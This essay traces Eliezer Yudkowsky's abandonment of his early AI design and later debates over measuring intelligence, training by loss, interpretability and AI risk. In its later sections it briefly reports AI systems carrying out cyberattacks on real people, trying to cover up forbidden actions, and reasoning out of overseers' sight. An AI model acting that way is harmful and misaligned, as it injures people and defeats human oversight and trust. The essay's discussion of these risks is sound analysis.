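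Looking back, Yudkowsky saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. So far as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably, a machine that hadn't yet found the meaning of life would keep collecting the means to pursue it.

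The commenter Roko thought Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic about optimization. Roko argued that plenty of agents don't maximize a utility function, and gave the example of a three-line program that outputs A, then B, then starts again. Another reader replied that this program maximizes a function that gives 1 to alternating As and Bs and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if the function can score whole histories, every agent is trivially a maximizer. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected utility maximizers, but he stood by the insight. His case against the 1997 design holds despite the objection, because it only requires that someone could build a powerful machine whose function assigns the wrong scores.

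The dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, puts the realization in "late 2002". In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he had missed the point for six years, which gives 2003 if he was counting from 1997. A commenter there remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than he said. Yudkowsky warns that he remembers why things happened to him better than when, or even in what order.

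### Jaynes and the full stop

Yudkowsky isn't sure whether he read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, before or after he saw what was wrong with his design. In a comment that September, he wrote that he thought he had come to appreciate Jaynes only afterward. The book came out in 2003, but drafts had circulated for years, so the publication date doesn't show which came first.

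He had been using Bayes's theorem long before that. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he recalls a puzzle about the chance that a mathematician has two boys, given that she volunteers that she has two children and at least one is a boy. A quarter of two-child families have two boys, and half have one of each. A mother of two boys can only mention a boy, but a mother of one of each is equally likely to mention the girl, so only half of those mothers would make this remark. Mothers of two boys who make the remark are therefore 1/4 of the total, and mothers of one of each who make it are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the answer is 1/2. If someone had instead asked her whether at least one was a boy, all the mothers of one of each would have said yes, and the answer would be 1/3.

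Yudkowsky solved this correctly, but he still thought of the theorem as one neat tool among many. Jaynes presented probability theory as a set of laws. He would reach the same answer by several legitimate methods, then take a conflicting answer and find the step where it had gone wrong. People may have to approximate the laws when exact calculation would take too much computing, but they lose accuracy when they do. In the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said that just as a car can't run without dissipating entropy, no process can produce an accurate map of the world unless it has Bayesian structure somewhere inside it.

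This gave him a new standard for plans and a reason to believe in a mathematics of intelligence. The would-be AI builders he argued with each had different ideas for making an AI friendly. They usually defended a plan by saying they couldn't see why it would fail, which only showed how little they knew. He realized that he had no better defense for his own plans.

So he "called a full stop". He threw out his old theories and decided to use a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that he couldn't do it any other way. He took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that can reason about and modify itself.

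Yudkowsky writes that stopping was hard, partly because people in the field respect someone who is ready to write code, and saying "I'm not ready" lowers a person's status. He had also never really felt that the future could be lost. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him, but he also refused to take comfort in having had no code to run. He compares what he had intended to do to building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger; good arguments for each step would not have stopped the bullet. A later reader thought that the world had been in little danger, because the young Yudkowsky understood the problem too poorly to build anything, and that the real harm was the waste of other people's money and several years.

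Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that halting was risky too. He thought that people who work on Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss something important, and that a group that insists on solving Friendliness before building an AI is unlikely to build one first. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness and AI design are a single problem, because doing the right thing is the whole AI and not a module. He added that researchers can't see what the problem requires until they stop thinking about competitors and time pressure. Legg replied that if somebody else launches the first powerful AI, it will kill the careful researchers anyway.

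## Two lasting disputes: the mathematics of intelligence and the standard of rigor

In the post, Yudkowsky says he was wrong to think there could be no mathematics of intelligence, but he doesn't set any out. By the end of the following month, readers could judge the claim against two candidates. Shane Legg, who had objected to Yudkowsky's full stop, had published one with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in a 2007 paper, "Universal Intelligence". Yudkowsky offered the other in an October 2008 essay, "Measuring Optimization Power".

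### Two measures of intelligence

Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, quotes Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they imagine putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate and adding up the results:

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over all environments, each written μ. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

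The young Yudkowsky did not expect an answer short enough to fit on a T-shirt, but this formula is. It is still a poor guide to building an intelligent system. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score, and the weights change with the choice of programming language. The formula also ignores computing time, so an agent could get a top score even if it searched every possibility for a billion years before each move.

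Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits. He ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit, so a fraction of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits. A safe with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 settings, and only one opens it, so someone who wants the safe open and opens it shows about 10 bits.

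A thief who works out the combination by listening to the lock therefore gets the same figure as a child who hits on it by spinning the dials at random. Yudkowsky soon added that intelligence means optimizing efficiently and across many domains, which rules out the child but not the thief. The count also depends on knowing what the agent wants. If someone could choose the agent's preferences after seeing the outcome, even a puddle would count as highly skilled at filling its hole.

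Neither measure has a term for whether the goals are good. If an environment rewards poisoning wells, an agent raises its Legg–Hutter score by poisoning more of them. Eliezer1997 would have found it hard to read morality into either formula, so a definition can be useful even when nobody can build an AI from it.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into new abilities. A program that has memorized every answer could score many bits of optimization but have no intelligence by this definition. There was mathematics to find, as Yudkowsky said in 2008, but researchers still haven't agreed on one formula as *the* mathematics of intelligence.

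### Simple training, complicated results

The companies that built today's strongest AI didn't wait for them to agree. These companies train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text. The prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If the network always gives the right word a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. Its perplexity is then 2² = 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

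This rule follows from probability theory. Suppose a certain word comes next 70% of the time. A network that gives it a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.88 bits when predicting whether the word appears, and one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 1.10 bits. On average, no forecast does better than the true probability. Yudkowsky learned from Jaynes to expect that kind of law behind any accurate picture of the world.

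Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, because a good predictor only has to store what it couldn't guess. He's compressor, a modest network that learns as it reads, shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 105 million. Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-word predictors are equivalent to compressors that keep their inputs in order. Either can be turned into the other with almost no extra error. This is exact mathematics about prediction, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is only prediction.

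OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a compressor. From afar, he says, modern AI might look like older software, with different techniques for different abilities. Yudkowsky's modular plan of January 2000 resembles that older software. Yudkowsky had thought that simple mathematics would trap researchers in toy problems, and he was wrong about that.

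"Less interpretable" is the part that supports the early view. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team has now moved most of its effort to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, away from what Smith calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

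Researchers had long worried about neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming much of the confusion on flaws in an early model and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, networks may be much easier to interpret than people feared, but they would still have an enormous number of parts.

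The early view was right, then, that a capable mind would be complicated inside, but wrong that the process for producing one must therefore be complicated too. Yudkowsky's own 2002 argument contained a counterexample. He argued from evolution that a mind must be an intricate system of parts, but natural selection, which made those parts, can be explained in about a sentence.

His comparison of the parts to a heart was also too rigid, because engineers can often delete many of a trained network's connections without much harm.

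### One number is not enough

Loss is also a poor substitute for a definition of intelligence. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to do things like write code and solve science problems.

A Chinese column by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives figures from Anthropic that show how much this matters. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, yet ranks third in ability with a score of 137.

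Pachocki proposes loss as a way to compare companies and inform shared safety standards. He doesn't treat it as intelligence itself, which would repeat the bait-and-switch that Yudkowsky complained about in the 1990s. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is useful for Pachocki's purpose but misses "at least half the picture". Loss also depends on how a model splits text into pieces, which makes companies' scores hard to compare.

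Still, reinforcement learning also has a simple target. It adjusts the model to raise its expected reward, which Legg and Hutter call V, on tasks the company has chosen rather than in every computable environment. So the failure of loss as a complete measure does not support the early view.

### Building a mind and trusting it

None of this required the understanding Yudkowsky demanded of himself after his full stop. Engineers who build a system by training need a numerical measure of whether their last change helped. They can then test the system to find out what it can do, much as the young Yudkowsky planned to recognize intelligence by its results.

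They can even see progress coming before they can explain it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls the night in mid-2023 after OpenAI's first convincing results on training models to reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

Forecasting which abilities will appear is much harder. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's data on 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's response to the same data, that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

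To trust an AI system, people need to predict its behavior as well as its ability. They need to know what it will do in situations its training never covered, including ones where it could misbehave without being caught. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The newest models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can't rely on reading their reasoning.

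Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this distinction in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than craft it, so they understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers but not the mind that results, and can't ensure that it has the goals they intend. This is the strongest remaining argument for the 2008 verdict. Companies could make AI more capable without a theory of minds, but loss and benchmark scores can't replace that theory when companies decide whether to give a machine power.

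Some of the people building AI now accept a version of this. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan adds that, given the uncertainties about alignment, people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, which is what the seed AI spends the day doing in Yudkowsky's playful 1999 schedule.

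### Did the later work meet the standard?

The reader who asked whether the post's rule about informal reasoning undercut the Institute's own warnings raised a real problem. Informal arguments may justify caution, but they are a much weaker basis for near-certainty, and the conclusion in the 2025 book's title is about as firm as one can be.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some predictions are easy even when the details are hard. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everyone knows the cube will melt. That is a fair point about prediction in general, but people are sure about the cube because they have often watched ice melt and physicists have an exact theory of why it does. Nobody has watched a superintelligence, and there is no comparable theory of what trained minds come to want.

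Critics were already asking for more precision in the 2008 comments on "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", the essay in which Yudkowsky described his full stop. One wanted a formal definition of "Friendly", or failing that, "a quantitative anything". Another compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny risk seems to justify endless delay. A third asked whether the same logic would have stopped the water wheel.

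Carl Shulman, another commenter, gave the most useful answer. People can already spend money to reduce the risk of extinction from asteroids, and that risk is fairly well known. If the risk from AI were low enough, it would make sense to work on asteroids instead. The case for the Institute therefore depends on a rough estimate of how likely an AI disaster is, and informal reasoning is bad at producing one.

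Legg's objection was more practical. He had argued that nobody should try to solve safety before having a concrete design, and Yudkowsky had answered that the two are one problem. Legg replied that this made the Institute's position worse, because one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, was unlikely to finish first. Vladimir Nesov responded that finishing faster is pointless without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome. A later reader suggested that being first might not matter, because one group's work on safety could be combined with another group's AI.

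Another reader imagined a carefully designed AI in which an arithmetic error raises the value of cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰. A proof about the design doesn't protect against such an error if the program doesn't match the design. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that safety can't be a separate part of an AI, but it also supports Legg's claim that people miss things when they have no concrete system to look at.

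Legg was right about the race. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which became a leading AI company, while the Institute never built its AI. He also has a good case on method, since Lindsey's team learns much of what it knows about misbehavior by studying real models. But Yudkowsky had complained that AI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out, because they feared someone else would win. Companies did go ahead before they understood their systems, and competition was one reason.

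Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a longer critique of the Institute in May 2012. He thought any theory of Friendliness that a team built a superintelligence around would probably contain some mistake, and that relying on it would be extremely dangerous. He preferred what he called tool AI, such as Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car, so a person can look at the plan and reject it. He also saw little evidence for the Institute's apparent belief that its people were unusually rational.

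Yudkowsky answered that a route is easy to check because everyone knows what a road is. But a plan to cure a disease, he argued, could have thousands of consequences, and the program would have to decide which ones to show people and how to describe them. To do that, it would need much of the same understanding of human values as an AI that acted for itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, accepted much of the criticism of the organization and admitted that it had not clearly answered some of the other objections in writing.

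Karnofsky was right that the Institute had paid too little attention to tools. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But companies soon gave chatbots the means to act, because customers wanted the work done for them and having a person approve every step was slow. Karnofsky later took the risk from AI much more seriously and wrote about why he had been dismissive.

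### The early record as evidence

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's early writings to argue that people should not give his estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers. His examples included Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone and his hope of building AI by about 2010. Garfinkel thought a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career.

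One researcher replied that anybody who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often kept them by never making big claims. On this view, readers should use a thinker's reputation to decide which ideas deserve attention, and Yudkowsky's ideas had deserved a great deal. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought this was separate from whether his probabilities were any good. By then most people in the debate took AI risk seriously, and it mattered a lot whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

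Garfinkel later corrected parts of his case. He wrote that he should either have defended his overall conclusion properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would have added caveats to one example or dropped it. He also thought he should have explained how he chose the examples, beyond calling them "cherry-picked". He had formed his impression while reading old papers and mailing lists, then used the cases that came to mind first.

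The choice of examples matters because a determined critic can find something embarrassing about almost anyone. Suppose half of all bold thinkers habitually overclaim, and a failed prediction of doom appears in the early work of 80% of the overclaimers but only 20% of the others. Finding such a prediction raises the chance that a given thinker overclaims from 50% to 80%. But if a critic searches decades of writing for any serious mistake, he might find one for 95% of the overclaimers and 70% of the others. Finding a mistake then raises the chance only to about 58%.

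Garfinkel's best example, the nanotechnology forecast, deserves more weight than that. He rejected the suggestion that it was like a silly high school essay, since few people that age decide that a new technology will kill everyone within a decade and then start an organization to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. It is good evidence that he can be very sure of a coming catastrophe on thin grounds, and so a reason to trust his stated confidence less.

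Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for admitting that he was wrong, though not too much. He gave up a belief he had built his life around, which many people never do. But criticizing Eliezer1996, his younger self, is easier than criticizing the person writing the essay. A commenter in 2008 said that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure, and asked how much his past mistakes had lowered his confidence in his current thinking.

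Yudkowsky once thought a superintelligence would be moral and now thinks it would probably kill everyone. His early errors don't settle whether his later arguments are sound. The claim that a machine could be very capable and still pursue bad goals doesn't depend on his reputation, because anyone can check that Legg and Hutter's formula allows for it. His record matters most for the steps in his argument that nobody can check yet, such as how likely a trained machine is to end up with bad goals and how much warning people would get.
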